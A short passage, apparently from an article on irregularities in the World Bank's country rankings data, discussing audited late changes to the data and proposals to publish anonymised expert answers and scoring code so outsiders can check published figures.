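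A public log of late changes would help too. The Bank's auditors counted 112 changes made to the data of three editions after the draft had circulated within the Bank for comment. Nine lacked a properly documented reason, and these were the irregularities that staff later reported. But a manager who knows about the log can invent a reason, and the team did look for changes to China's data that it could defend. Alfaro and colleagues therefore wanted the Bank to publish each expert's answers without names, along with the code that turned them into scores, so that outsiders could see when a published figure departed from the experts' answers.
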